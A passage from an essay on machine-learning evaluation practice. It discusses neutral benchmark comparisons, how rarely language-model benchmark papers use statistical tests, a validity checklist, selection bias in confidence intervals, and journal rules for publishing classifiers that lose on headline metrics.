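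Neutral researchers still have to choose datasets and metrics, and they could choose any of the 288 defensible designs that Nießl and colleagues tried. Neutrality removes a motive for choosing a favourable design, but researchers could still pick an unusual one by chance. If a neutral comparison becomes influential, developers will tune their next methods to its datasets, so it needs new data from time to time.

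### Statistical tests and checklists

A statistical test can show whether a lead is larger than the noise in the test set, but authors often don't run one. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced suitable language-model benchmarks. Only 16.0% of these used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Exact matching, which counts an answer only if it agrees with the official one, was used in 81.3% and was the only metric in 40.7%. Evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to appeared in 53.4%.

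The reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them read the same paper, so small differences between these percentages mean little. But 16% is low enough that errors of judgement wouldn't change the conclusion. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define what the benchmark measures.
2. Keep unrelated skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
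3. Choose representative questions.
4. State the limitations of any reused data.
5. Prepare for contamination.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors that models make.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity, including the choice of metric.

They turned these into a checklist, and suggest that authors publish it as an appendix and explain any item they skip. They illustrate it on GSM8K but don't test whether developers who use it build better benchmarks. Authors could easily fill it in without much thought, for example by justifying a metric with "As is standard", the phrase Opitz found in descriptions of competitions.

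Statistical tests also have a limit, because an ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct for selection. Suppose a group tries 100 independent classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, on 10,000 cases. The best score averages about 90.75%, and a 95% interval around that score, from about 90.16% to 91.34%, excludes the true accuracy. Reporting the interval without the number of attempts would make the inflated score look more trustworthy.

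### Publishing models that don't win

None of this helps a classifier like C if reviewers reject it for its F1. Some venues, including ACL Rolling Review and *PLOS ONE*, already have rules against such rejections. The proposed conference track for refutations and critiques would suit a paper showing that a celebrated method loses to a simple baseline.

Such rules may not be enough. The policy at *PLOS ONE* may have reduced the clustering of ROC AUC values just above 0.8 that White and colleagues found, but the clustering remained. There is no similar measurement for the ACL guidelines because Purkayastha and colleagues did not compare reviews from before and after the rule.

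Under a more specific rule, authors could name a secondary metric and the users it serves, and reviewers would judge the classifier by that metric. C would then be publishable as a high-recall classifier, with its low F1 reported next to its high F2. This seems to be the most direct way to get more such classifiers published, but it is untested.

Authors would have to name the metric before seeing the test results. Otherwise, a rule meant to rescue good classifiers would also let through many that were just lucky. Suppose a new classifier is no better than its rival and has a 50% chance of beating it on any one metric. With five unrelated metrics to choose from, it would win on at least one 97% of the time. Real metrics overlap, so the chance would be lower in practice.
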